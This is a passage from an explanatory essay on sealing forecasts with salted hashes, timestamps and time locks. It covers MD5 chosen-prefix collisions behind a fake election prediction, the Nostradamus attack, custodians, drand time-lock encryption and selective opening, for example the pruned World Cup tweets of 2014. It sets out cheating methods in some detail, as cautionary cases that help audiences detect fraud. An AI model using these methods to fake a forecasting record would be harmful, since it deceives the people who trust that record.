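Blaze and Jutta Degener, who were more than a thousand miles away, suspected that the first ten digits were an ISBN, the number that identifies a published book. The digits matched the 1995 edition of *Random House Webster's College Dictionary*. They found a library copy, turned to page 275 and counted to the fourteenth entry from the bottom, which was "compact disc". Randi confirmed that the box contained one.

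The code failed to hide the object because it contained no secret. A reader needed only a dictionary, and the digits identified which one. An ISBN-10 ends with a check digit that depends on the other nine, so only about one in eleven random ten-digit numbers passes the test. These digits pass it, so a reader could have gained some confidence that they were an ISBN before going to a library.

The code was not binding either, because Randi had not published the rule for reading it. Blaze points out that if "14" means the first column and fourth entry, the same page gives the *Communist Manifesto*. With a little ingenuity, people could make the code stand for almost anything, and Randi could have used another reading to reject a psychic who had named the right object. A forecaster who posts a hash without naming the function, or without saying how she combined the text and salt, keeps some of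 the same freedom.

A cryptographer would tell Randi to use a proper hash commitment, but Blaze thought this would not have helped. The challenge was meant to educate the public, and Randi would have had to explain what a matching hash proves to people who believe in magical powers. Even experts can find it hard to judge whether a protocol is fair, and Blaze knew of no secure one that an ordinary person could easily understand. He compared the problem to electronic voting, where election officials had almost universally ignored provably secure designs because voters could not understand them. Randi could have displayed the box in a public place and opened it at an advertised ceremony, but a professional magician would know ways to rig that.

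Blaze's objection applies to sealed forecasts too. Free software can check a hash, but people need some expertise, or trust in someone who has it, to understand why a match is evidence. The engineer's colleagues might find her envelope more convincing. To persuade both them and a cryptographer, she can post a hash and leave a printed copy of the file with someone they trust.

### Twelve winners of one election

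A matching hash can also mislead people who do not ask which function produced it. On 30 November 2007 three cryptographers, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, announced that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict who would win the following November. To avoid influencing voters, they said, they would publish only a hash of the document:

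3D515DEAD7AA16560ABA3E9DF05CBC80

Further down the page, they admitted that they had made twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner and all with this hash. They published ten, which named Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey, among others, and kept two back as a puzzle. After the election, they could have shown only the correct file.

The hash came from MD5, an older function with a 128-bit output. MD5 splits a file into 512-bit blocks and processes them in order. It keeps a 128-bit running value, which starts at a fixed public number and changes with each block. The value after the last block is the hash. If two different files reach the same running value after the same number of blocks, and are identical from then on, they have the same hash.

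In 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues showed how to make this happen. Their colliding blocks looked like random characters, and the two files had to be identical everywhere else, which limited their use for cheating. Stevens and his co-authors removed the need for identical text by showing how to take any two texts and compute random-looking blocks to add to each, so that the running values matched. Cryptographers call this a chosen-prefix collision.

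In *Chosen-prefix collisions*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger illustrate the method with a soccer match. A self-styled prophet writes three messages, one each for an Ajax win, a Feyenoord win and a draw. He makes the first two collide, then makes their shared running value collide with the third. He publishes the common hash the day before the match and takes bets on whether he can predict the result.

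Each collision merges two running values into one, so the twelve election files needed eleven collisions, just as a knockout tournament with twelve players needs eleven matches. The team began with eight files and added four more, including one for Al Gore, after he was named a joint winner of that year's Nobel Peace Prize. They did not have to redo any earlier work. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC.

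They hid the colliding blocks in an image that PDF readers never display. Even a bit-by-bit examination of one file would have revealed only one candidate's name. An expert might have wondered about the block of random data, but could not have deduced from one file that eleven others existed. The Obama file turned out to be correct, and its hash had been public for almost a year.

A cheat could do the same with "The probability of X by 2030 is NN%", whose 101 versions, from 0% to 100%, need 100 collisions. *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2012) reports that by 2009 each collision took about a day on a standard PC. Fifty PCs could prepare every possible forecast in about a week, because the tournament has seven rounds, each taking about a day.

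### The Nostradamus attack

The twelve-file trick works only if the cheat has thought of the right answer in advance. In the Nostradamus attack, which John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno described and named in 2005, the cheat publishes a hash first and writes the prediction after the event. The attack works against hash functions that, like MD5, carry a running value from one block to the next.

The cheat starts with a huge number of different running values, say 2^k. He finds blocks that make them collide in pairs, then does the same with the results until only one value remains. Together, these collisions form a structure shaped like half a diamond. He computes a hash from the final value and publishes it. He now has many routes to the published hash but has not yet written a prediction.

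After the event, he writes down what happened. He adds random blocks to this text until its running value equals one of the 2^k values he started with, and then attaches the blocks that lead from there to the published hash. He has to fix the total length beforehand because functions of this type include it in the calculation.

If he prepares more starting values, the final search gets shorter but the preparation takes longer. For a hash of n bits, the preparation takes about 2^(n/2 + k/2 + 2) steps and the search about 2^(n−k). With a 128-bit hash, the two are roughly equal when k is 41:

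preparation: 2^(64 + 20.5 + 2) = 2^86.5

search: 2^(128 − 41) = 2^87

This is far less work than reversing the hash, which takes 2^128 steps, but the search alone would still take a thousand graphics cards, each computing ten billion hashes a second, about half a million years. Stevens and colleagues found a way to make MD5 collide with somewhat less computation, but in 2012 they still judged the full attack infeasible because of the time and storage it needs. A cheating forecaster seldom needs the full attack. An election, for example, has only a few plausible winners, so a cheat can prepare a file for each.

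### Choosing a safe format and a safe function

An audience can make cheating harder by accepting only plain text. A PDF can contain data that readers never see, but in a text file the colliding blocks would appear as a long stretch of gibberish. A salt also looks like gibberish, but a 128-bit salt is too short to hold the colliding blocks, since the shortest ones that Stevens and colleagues describe take up 596 bits for each text.

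MD5 is unsafe even for short files. A cheat can write two forecasts and try different salts on both until a hash of one matches a hash of the other. This takes about 2^64 attempts, or about three weeks on the same thousand graphics cards.

The audience can also dictate the opening words of the hidden text, such as the forecaster's name, the question and a random string that someone else draws on the day. This ties the text to one subject and makes any collisions the forecaster prepared earlier useless, since the blocks in a collision depend on everything before them. But she can start preparing new collisions as soon as she knows the opening words, so the audience should give her little time to post the hash.

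The most important precaution is to use a current hash function. The table shows roughly how many steps each attack takes if the function has no weakness to exploit, and whether anyone has published a collision.

| Function | Hash length | Reversing | Collision | Nostradamus attack | Published collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 bits | 2^128 | 2^64 | 2^87 | 2004 |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | 2^160 | 2^80 | 2^108 | 2017 |
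| SHA-256 (SHA-2 family) | 256 bits | 2^256 | 2^128 | 2^172 | none |
| SHA3-256 (SHA-3 family) | 256 bits | 2^256 | 2^128 | no gain over reversing | none |

Breaking MD5 takes much less work than the table suggests. By 2009 the simplest kind of collision took 2^16 steps, or about 65,000, which a computer completes in a fraction of a second. When the election stunt appeared, Stevens was already urging people, through his research institute CWI in Amsterdam, to move from MD5 to safer functions such as SHA-2.

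SHA-1 failed more slowly. In 2005 Wang's group showed that finding a collision should take 2^69 steps instead of 2^80, and in their 2007 announcement Stevens and colleagues wrote that SHA-1 would most probably fail eventually, as MD5 had. In 2017 a team from Google and Stevens's institute published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, the kind that made the twelve election files possible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has told users to stop relying on SHA-1 by the end of 2030, but it is already unsafe for new commitments.

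Either SHA-256 or SHA3-256 is a good choice. Their designs are very different, so an attack that breaks one might well not work on the other. A cautious forecaster can post both hashes of the same file, so that a cheat would need two texts that collide under both functions, but then a flaw in either function could expose the text early.

None of the cryptographic findings that AI companies announced in late 2026 points to a weakness in SHA-2 or SHA-3. The details of some remain secret, but Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads the US government's warning as a sign of trouble with elliptic curves, which are used for exchanging keys and signing messages. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement, posted by OpenAI on 5 December, that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, one of which builds signatures from hash functions.

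A forecast sealed in 2026 may stay closed until 2040, and its hash function could weaken by then. A new way to find collisions would not help a forecaster who had prepared only one text, because she would need to find a second text that matched the hash she had already published. Nobody has a practical way to do that, even with MD5. A short plain-text forecast with an MD5 hash from 1998 would therefore still be good evidence, provided that something other than the hash itself showed that the hash dated from 1998.

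## Proving the date and opening on schedule

A hash doesn't show when it was made. If the app had been delayed, the engineer could have written her forecast on 2 October, hashed it, and told her team that the hash came from March. To prove the date, she needs someone else to have held the commitment, or something computed from it, before anyone knew the outcome.

### Posts, copies and newspapers

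A dated forum post is weak proof of when she committed to her forecast, because many forums let people edit a post without changing its date. She could publish a meaningless string in March and replace it with a real hash in October, and the forum's administrators could do the same. Outside copies make this much harder. If a reader quotes the hash in a reply or a web archive saves the page, she would have to get those copies changed too. A rival's copy is better evidence than several held by friends, who might agree to change theirs.

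Publishers can overstate what their own pages prove. In May 2026 Anthropic promised on its ledger of software flaws that the hashes would let people prove the date of each commitment. By November it had replaced this promise with its warning about the dates. An outside copy of the page preserves the May wording.

Before the internet, a forecaster could have published the string in a small newspaper advertisement. Libraries keep the paper for decades, and nobody can alter every copy. The disadvantages are the cost and the wait for the next edition.

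### Timestamping authorities and linked timestamps

A timestamping authority is a service that certifies when it received a hash. The forecaster sends it a hash, and it adds the time, signs the two together with a secret key and returns the result as a certificate. The service never sees the text, and the date is accurate to about a second. However, a bribed authority can sign a false date, and so can anyone who steals its key. If mathematicians break the signature method, anyone can forge certificates for any past date. This is a current concern for elliptic-curve signatures, given Valsorda's reading of the US government's warning. People who hold certificates can protect themselves by getting a new timestamp of another kind before the method is broken.

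Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, two researchers at the American telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, addressed the problem of the dishonest authority in a 1991 paper, *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. Their idea was to chain the certificates together. In simplified form, if the k-th customer sends the hash h_k at time t_k, the service computes

L_k = H(L_(k−1) ‖ t_k ‖ h_k)

where H is a hash function and L_(k−1) is the link it gave the previous customer. Every link therefore depends on all the earlier ones. To slip in a forecast with last year's date, the service would have to recompute every link since then, and the new links would no longer match the ones its other customers hold.

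The service could still invent an entire false chain if all its customers colluded with it. Publishing one link in a newspaper prevents this, because no one can then change the links before it. Surety, a company that grew out of this work, began printing a weekly hash in *The New York Times* in 1995.

### OpenTimestamps and Bitcoin

A commenter on Kokotajlo's question suggested writing the hash into the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy. OpenTimestamps, which the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd launched in 2016, does this free of charge:

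1. The forecaster's software mixes a random value into the hash of her file and sends the result to one or more servers.
2. A server collects hashes from many users, joins them in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.
3. The server puts the final hash into a Bitcoin transaction.
4. The forecaster receives a small proof file with the other hashes that someone needs to get from hers to the final one. For a batch of a million, that is 20 hashes.

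To check the date, a reader follows the steps in the proof file and looks up the result in the blockchain. The reader doesn't need to trust the servers, which may no longer be running. To backdate an entry, someone would have to redo the enormous computation behind the old block and every block since. The proof relies on hashing rather than signatures, so it would also remain valid if someone broke elliptic-curve cryptography.

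Bitcoin timestamps are imprecise. The miner who creates a block chooses its stated time, and the network accepts this if it is later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks and no more than about two hours ahead of the network's own time. It is safest to treat a timestamp as accurate only to the day. One transaction can cover any number of hashes, which makes the scheme efficient but also means the audience can't tell how many forecasts the author stamped.

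### What a timestamp leaves open

A timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain date. Someone could stamp a letter from 1950 today. This does no harm to most forecasts, since a correct forecast is more impressive if it is older than its timestamp. It matters when a tournament requires everyone to forecast in the same week, or when a forecaster says that she has taken account of yesterday's news. To show that her text is recent, she can include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as the latest Bitcoin block's hash. The random string that an audience dictates to defeat prepared collisions serves the same purpose.

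A timestamp does not show who wrote the text. A rival could copy the engineer's hash on the day she posts it, timestamp it himself, and claim the forecast as his when she reveals it. If her name is inside the hashed file, he cannot remove it without changing the hash. But anyone can type her name into a file, so she should also post the hash from an account people know to be hers, or sign the hash.

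### Research plans hashed on the author's own computer

Some scientists now hash a plan or prediction before they run an experiment but never give the hash to anyone else. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, studied how groups of AI language models come to agree on right or wrong answers, and predicted how few messages each model would have to read before the group could no longer settle on the wrong answer. A file holding this prediction is timestamped 23 August 2026, and the project's repository records its SHA-256 hash. Fukushima describes these as "local records, not a third-party registry".

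A hash that has not been shared with outsiders protects against accidental changes but not against a dishonest author, who can reset the computer's clock, rewrite the file and compute a new hash. In this case, the prediction's failure is better evidence that it was honest. The groups settled on the wrong answer far more often than it allowed, and a dishonest author has little reason to backdate a wrong prediction. That argument does not extend to the files dated 25 and 27 August, which support the paper's more successful tests, so readers have to trust Fukushima about those files.

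Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, is unusually frank about the same weakness. The paper tests how language models lose track of a long, easy task, and lists eleven hashed planning documents. Serval states that a hash cannot show when a document was written, and that the evidence for the order of events is a log dated by the author's own machine, with a copy of the repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Serval also discloses that one plan was formally sealed after someone had read the table of results it concerned, and so does not call that test preregistered.

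An outside timestamp would have helped, but it would not have proved that the plan came before the experiment. Serval's log records one plan at 22:41 on 12 August and the first data at 23:58, 77 minutes later. Bitcoin timestamps are too imprecise to resolve that gap, though a timestamping authority could date the plan to the second. The experiment's start time would still come from Serval's machine. A dishonest researcher could also run an experiment privately, write a plan to fit the results, get it stamped, and run everything again.

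Events in the outside world are harder to try out in advance. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model's reading of market notices improves forecasts of sudden price rises in Australia. They froze their protocol and hashed it locally, and they acknowledge that no third party can vouch for the timing. Their test covered 15 August to 17 October 2026, but they settled one of the rules after counting the types of notice in files they had already captured from that period. Even a timestamp on the final protocol would not have shown that they had avoided looking at the prices, which were public. They report that they read none before the final freeze. If they had timestamped their finished forecasting models by 14 August, readers would not have had to rely on that report.

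### Four ways to arrange the opening

A date proves that the forecaster committed to her forecast in time, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will ever see the text. She can always reveal it early, since she knows what it says. The arrangements differ in who else can reveal it early and who can keep it sealed.

| Arrangement | Who else could open early | Who could prevent the opening |
|---|---|---|
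| Author's promise | Nobody, if she keeps the file safe | The author |
| Custodian | The custodian, or a thief | The custodian |
| Time-lock puzzle | Anyone with much faster hardware or a mathematical shortcut | Nobody, but someone has to do the computation |
| Threshold time-lock encryption | Enough members of a network acting together | Enough members who stop taking part |

An author's promise to reveal the forecast later is the most private arrangement but also the least reliable, because she may die, lose the salt, or decide not to reveal what she wrote. Losing the salt is as bad as losing the text, because nobody can check the text against the hash without it.

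### The sealed notes of the Paris Academy of Sciences

The longest-running custodian of this kind is probably the Academy of Sciences in Paris, which has accepted sealed notes, or *plis cachetés*, since the early eighteenth century. A scientist hands in a closed envelope, which the Academy dates, numbers and files unread. The author can ask for it back or have it opened. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier deposited a note in November 1772 to secure his claim to the discovery that sulfur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and he had it opened the following May.

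Many authors never came back to have their notes opened. A rule of 1860 lets the Academy open a note after a hundred years without the author's consent, but that is far too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the author's next idea.

Wolfgang Doeblin's note shows the strengths and weaknesses of the system. Doeblin, a 24-year-old mathematician, was serving in the French army in February 1940 when he sent the Academy a manuscript about equations for random motion. He killed himself that June, as German troops were about to capture him. The envelope stayed closed for sixty years, until the historian Bernard Bru had learned of it and Doeblin's family agreed to an opening. In May 2000, mathematicians found that Doeblin had anticipated part of a theory, now a basic tool of finance, that the Japanese mathematician Kiyosi Itô built independently in the 1940s.

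If Doeblin had only promised to reveal his text later, his death would have prevented it. The Academy kept the text safe and secret through an occupation, and its register proved the date. But it had no instruction to open the envelope at a useful time. If Bru had not searched for it, the hundred-year rule would have kept it closed until 2040.

### How the Sealed app works

Sealed, the web app that George built, is a custodian with a calendar. When a user submits a premise, a claim and a reveal date, the app does the following:

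1. It sends the claim, unencrypted, to an automatic moderation service run by OpenAI. If the service flags the text as offensive, the app rejects it and tells the user why.
2. It encrypts the claim with a fresh key from Amazon's key management service. It then encrypts that key with a master key, which stays with Amazon, and stores the encrypted claim and encrypted key in a database.
3. It generates a random value, which serves as a salt, and computes the SHA-256 hash of the word "sealed", the random value and the claim, with colons between them.
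4. It publishes the premise and the hash.
5. On the reveal date, it asks Amazon to unlock the key, decrypts the claim, hashes it again and checks the result against the original hash.
6. It publishes the claim and the random value, so that anyone can repeat the check.

The user cannot stop step 5, which is the main advantage over a promise, but George can. He could also use his access to decrypt a claim early. This would leave traces in the logs, but the logs are his and Amazon's, and users have no routine way to inspect them. He is considering single-use keys, which would not stop a rogue administrator but would make an early opening apparent.

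George chose not to give users the only key because the app would then need their help to open claims. He also wanted to moderate claims, which requires readable text. As a result, anyone who wants to seal a dangerous idea about AI has to send it to an AI company first.

Opening a claim on schedule also depends on the site's survival. George runs it on donations and mostly free services, and says that if it does not catch on he will close it to new users but honor existing claims until their dates. That promise is reasonable for a claim that opens next year but weak for one that opens in 2040. Users can read their own sealed claims, but the app publishes the random value only at the reveal. If the site disappeared before then, a user without that value could not match the text to the hash. A careful user would ask for the value, save the hash, and get an independent timestamp for the hash,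 since the site's own dates depend on George's database.

### Time-lock puzzles

In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a lock with no custodian, in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*. The author encrypts the text and hides the key behind a calculation that takes a chosen amount of time. She multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number a and a number of steps t. The answer to the puzzle is

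b = a^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A reader finds b by squaring a, taking the remainder, squaring that, and so on, t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one.

The author has a shortcut because she knows p and q. She computes

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), then b = a^e mod n

which takes a moment even if t is in the trillions. She adds b to the encryption key, publishes the sum with the encrypted text and the numbers n, a and t, and destroys p and q.

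For example, let p = 11, q = 23, a = 2 and t = 10, so n is 253. The reader squares ten times modulo 253, getting 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The author divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 10 × 22 = 220, which leaves a remainder of 144, then calculates 2^144 modulo 253 and also gets 71. The shortcut saves no work with numbers this small, but as t grows, the author's work hardly increases, while the reader's increases in proportion to t.

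In 1999, Rivest set a public test, a puzzle called LCS35, for a time capsule at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Laboratory for Computer Science, which was celebrating its 35th anniversary. The puzzle required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, which he intended to take about 35 years, allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years, at roughly 720,000 squarings a second. Another team, using specialized hardware, was weeks away from finishing a run that took about two months.

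A forecast locked in that way for 2034 would have come out about fifteen years early. A puzzle fixes the amount of computation needed to open it, so its author has to guess how fast chips and software will improve. Anyone who could factor n back into p and q could also skip the computation. An obscure forecast is just as likely to open late or never. Fabrot used years of computing time to solve a famous puzzle, but few people would do that to read a stranger's old forecast of interest rates.

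### Threshold time-lock encryption

A newer method uses a network to keep time. Drand is a public source of random numbers run by the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organizations. Each member holds a share of a secret key. At regular intervals, members use their shares to sign the number of the current round. Once enough of them have signed, anyone can combine the results into one signature for the network. No member can produce it alone.

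Drand's tlock software turns these signatures into keys. Drand's main network for this purpose, quicknet, publishes a signature every three seconds, one per numbered round, so any future date corresponds to a round. The forecaster encrypts her text with the network's public key and the number of the round she wants. Only that round's signature, which does not exist yet, can unlock the text. Once the network publishes the signature, anybody with a copy of the encrypted text can read it with almost no computation.

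A higher threshold makes it harder for members to open texts early, but it also takes fewer departures to stop texts from opening at all. In a network of 20 members that needs 11 to sign, any 11 could secretly sign a future round and read everything locked to it, and any 10 could block all openings by leaving. If the network required 16 signatures, opening early would take 16 conspirators, but five departures would keep every text closed for good.

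George's view that timed-release encryption is not mature enough to use is fair for long locks but too pessimistic for short ones, because the service has been public since 2023. Quicknet replaced an earlier network, fastnet, within months, and text locked to a network stays closed after a shutdown unless the members have kept their shares and agree to use them. The method also relies on elliptic curves, so either the trouble that Valsorda suspects or a large quantum computer could expose locked texts early. These risks are small for a forecast about next year, but someone making a forecast about 2040 would do better to keep a second copy with a custodian.

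Neither kind of time lock proves that there is a forecast inside, so an author can lock up gibberish and nobody will know until the lock opens. She should also publish a salted hash of the forecast and put the text and salt inside the lock. Readers then have a short commitment to copy and timestamp now, and they can check the contents against it later.

### Opening on an event

Sometimes the right time to open a sealed text depends on an event. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published fifteen hashes of documents about unrepaired software flaws that its Mythos Preview model had found, and about programs that exploit them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once the flaw was fixed, or at the latest 90 plus 45 days after reporting it to the software's maintainers. They conceded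 that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, which "could be empty".

In July the post still showed fifteen hashes without their documents. The documents were not necessarily late, because the 135 days for a flaw reported on the day of the post ran until 20 August. But the list gives no reporting dates, so an outsider cannot work out when each document is due.

Anthropic later started a larger ledger and has opened many of its entries. It adds a flaw's severity to the entry once it has reported the flaw, and the other details when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an opened entry. The reader downloads the original record and compares its SHA-3 hash with the one in the ledger. The company has fixed the record's format, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces.

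One opened entry describes a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines. It resembles a flaw committed to in one of the April hashes, in which a malicious guest machine could write to its host's memory. Even if they are the same flaw, the entry does not open the April commitment, because the ledger hashes a different document with a different version of SHA-3. To open that commitment, Anthropic would have to publish the exact file it hashed in April.

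About three weeks after the ledger launched, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, counted ten entries that had passed the 90-day mark without being opened and another 168 that would reach it within a month (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Garrity also found the deadline unclear. In one passage of its policy, Anthropic promises details after 90 days or a repair, whichever comes first, but in another it says it generally waits 45 days after a repair before publishing full details. The policy also allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and lets Anthropic change deadlines in extenuating circumstances. A forecaster who ties opening to an event needs to write the opening rule as carefully as the forecast, so that others can tell whether she has broken it.

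A forecaster who ties the opening to an event needs someone to decide whether it has happened. A time lock cannot do this, so she or a custodian must. It helps if the event is public and outside her control, such as a repair by another organization. If the condition is "when I judge it safe," readers have only her promise to open the forecast. If the trigger is the event she predicted, the text will be released only if she was right, so the forecast also needs a final date for release.

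### When the text is still dangerous

In October 1939 the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski deposited with the Paris Academy a sealed note on how to produce a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium. It stayed closed until the late 1940s, by which time other countries had built reactors and bombs. An automatic opening could have been disastrous, since a time lock set for 1943 would have opened the note during the German occupation of Paris.

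The weakness of a lock that nobody can stop is that the author must choose the opening date when she knows least about what the world will be like then. Once she has published an encrypted text, she cannot withdraw it, and it may come out early if someone breaks the encryption. A salted hash is safer because it does not contain the text. If a text might stay dangerous, she can publish only the hash and leave the text with a custodian who can delay its release.

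A limit on how long a forecast can stay secret can force the same bad choice, even when its opening is tied to an event. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic knew of repairs for only 629 of the 5,087 software flaws it had reported, or about one in eight. Many of the rest were recent, but some maintainers will miss any deadline. Publishing an unrepaired flaw warns users and puts pressure on the maintainer, but also helps attackers. Security researchers accept that risk because a repair usually exists or can be written, whereas there may be no repair for a dangerous idea about AI strategy. Anthropic's rules also allow it to withdraw a report after publishing it, leaving the hash and some identifying details on the page, but this doesn't remove copies that other people have made.

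When a forecaster delays opening a prediction to protect the public, readers can't tell whether she is hiding a mistake. She can reduce this problem by sealing two files, each with its own salt. One contains the event, deadline and probability, and the other contains the dangerous reasoning. She posts both hashes together, opens the forecast on schedule and keeps the reasoning sealed. An analyst who expects a particular kind of cyberattack by 2028 could then show that she gave it a 70 percent probability without explaining how to carry it out.

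Splitting the text fails when describing the event would reveal the secret, for example when merely naming an attack would tell people that it is possible. The forecaster then needs a custodian and a rule, published the day she seals the forecast. The rule could name two or three reviewers to read the text on the opening date, require them to announce publicly whether they are extending the secrecy, and limit each extension to a year. The audience would still have to trust the reviewers' judgment, though not the forecaster's judgment of her own case.

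## Selective opening: when only the correct predictions are revealed

In selective opening, a forecaster seals several predictions and reveals only the ones that turn out to be correct. She can salt and hash each prediction, timestamp it on the Bitcoin blockchain, and open the correct ones on schedule, but her record will still mislead people who check it because it leaves out the incorrect ones.

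Neither a hash nor a timestamp can show that an author has revealed every forecast they sealed. The hash of a text is the same whether its author sealed one forecast or a thousand, and a timestamp on one document cannot rule out the existence of others. To rule them out, the audience would have to know every place where the author could have left a commitment.

### Quirrell's unopened prediction

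Readers paid unusually close attention to the hash that Quirinus_Quirrell posted on LessWrong on 28 January 2011. The username came from a scheming professor in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel by Yudkowsky that many people on the site followed, and readers enjoyed guarding against a trick. They copied the hash into three comments that Quirrell could not edit, and someone suggested that everyone keep a copy. The Internet Archive saved the page in early 2012. When a reader worried that SHA-1 might soon be broken, Quirrell posted hashes of the same text made with three other functions.

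The date and the binding were therefore about as secure as anyone could want. But one reader pointed out that Quirrell never had to mention the prediction again if it was false. Another proposed asking about it periodically and assuming it was wrong if nothing came out within a few months. A third asked whether it concerned only the novel and, if so, whether Quirrell would reveal it by the time the novel was complete. Yudkowsky finished the novel in 2015.

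Nearly eight years after the post, a commenter noted that the text had still not appeared, and that they had seen many hashed predictions but never an opened one. The commenter wrote that a successful opening would now be about as impressive as a lottery win, given the number of losing tickets lying around. Quirrell does not seem to have revealed the text since then, and George mentions no opening when he quotes the post.

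People do sometimes open hashed predictions. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called orthonormal sealed a guess about the next chapter of the same novel and later published the text. The first reader to check it got a different hash because the software had added an invisible line break. Removing the line break made the hashes match.

Quirrell's silence is only weak evidence that the prediction failed, because the post gave no date by which anyone would know the outcome. Quirrell may have lost the text or lost interest. A second LessWrong user, when asked, refused to reveal the text behind a hash and said it had never been a prediction, only something they might have wanted to prove they had written in advance. A critic replied that they would now treat anything from this user as filtered evidence. The user accepted that even if the text had been a correct prediction, readers should have given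 no credit for it, because there had been no promise to reveal it. Any audience should give a forecaster credit only if she called the text a forecast and gave an opening date when she posted the commitment.

### The arithmetic of hidden misses

Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists of answers, and a cheat can seal all of them. This takes about a thousandth of a second on a computer that makes a million hashes per second. Once the results are known, exactly one list is entirely correct. If the cheat opens that list and doesn't mention the other 1,023, the audience sees a score that someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting. If the cheat thinks a perfect score would look too suspicious, they can instead open one of the ten lists with nine correct answers.

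If the forecaster can seal each answer separately, she needs only 20 commitments to appear right on all ten questions. She seals a yes and a no for each question, then opens the ten that proved correct.

The damage is easier to measure with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be under two explanations. Suppose a skilled forecaster is right 80 percent of the time on questions of this kind, and a guesser 50 percent. Someone seals one forecast, has to open it, and turns out to be right. The evidence favors skill by

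0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6

to 1. If the audience had thought skill and guessing equally likely, it should now put the chance of skill at about 62 percent.

Now suppose that she sealed five independent forecasts and opens only one that came true. To have something to show, she needed at least one hit:

skilled: 1 − 0.2^5 = 0.99968

guesser: 1 − 0.5^5 = 0.96875

ratio: 0.99968 / 0.96875 ≈ 1.03

The audience should move from 50 percent to about 51. Almost anyone who seals five forecasts will have a hit to display, so displaying one is hardly evidence of anything. If the other four all missed and the audience could see them, the same hit would be part of a record that favors guessing by about 24 to 1. If all five had to come out and all were right, the record would favor skill by 1.6^5, or about 10 to 1. (How many forecasts a useful record needs is a separate question.)

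A forecaster's silence is also informative if the audience knows when to expect a commitment to be opened. If she has a single public commitment with a deadline and opens it only if she is right, a missed deadline means that she was wrong, and the likelihood ratio favors guessing by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 to 1. An audience that knows every commitment and deadline can count the wrong forecasts even if she never opens them. It can't do this for commitments that it never knew about or has forgotten, or that have no deadline.

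### The World Cup tweets of 2014

On 13 July 2014 Germany beat Argentina 1–0 in the World Cup final, with Mario Götze scoring in the second half of extra time. A Twitter account called @FifNdhs appeared to have known this beforehand. *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* (Lumley, 2014) lists its five tweets. In the first, the account promised to prove that FIFA was corrupt. In the others, it predicted that Germany would win 1–0, that Germany would win in extra time, that Götze would score, and that there would be a goal in the second half of extra time.

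The "FIFA Corruption" Twitter account posted its correct predictions before the match, but its owner had tweeted a great many possible outcomes and then deleted the wrong ones, according to screenshots described in International Business Times' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal* (2014). The deleted tweets included predictions of an Argentina win on penalties and goals by Toni Kroos and Rodrigo Palacio, the technology site Lowyat.net reported in *did a twitter account really predicted the outcome of the 2014 fifa* (2014). By then, people had shared the Götze tweet about 74,000 times and a tweet exposing the trick just over a thousand times.

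A more careful cheat could have avoided leaving screenshots by making the guesses on a locked account, deleting the wrong ones, and unlocking the account after the match. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) mentions a tutorial on this method from another sports site, SBNation.

The trick needed few tweets because each one made a separate claim. As a rough illustration, 10 + 6 + 20 + 4 = 40 tweets could cover ten scorelines, six ways for the match to end, twenty goalscorers and four periods of play. Putting every combination in its own tweet would take up to 10 × 6 × 20 × 4 = 4,800. The tweets that remained looked like one detailed prediction, but their author never had to get the whole combination right in a single tweet.

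Lumley considers a dated tweet good evidence of a prediction only if many people shared it before the event, or if a single tweet described something massively improbable, such as Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semifinal. Early sharing helps because people who share a tweet beforehand cannot know which one will come true. Improbability is weaker evidence for hashes than for tweets, because a short program can write and seal a million forecasts, while nobody wants to type and delete a million tweets. Even a correct million-to-one forecast therefore proves little unless the audience knows how many commitments there were. Hashes also hide the evidence of pruning. A screenshot of @FifNdhs taken before the match showed contradictory predictions, but nobody could have seen the contradictions if the predictions had been hashed.

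### Ledgers, fixed lists and deadlines

A forecaster can't prove that she has sealed no other predictions, so the practical solution is to give her credit only for those in one public ledger that she names in advance. The ledger numbers each entry, lists its opening date and keeps it permanently, so anyone can count the entries that are overdue. The Sealed app bans deletion for this reason.

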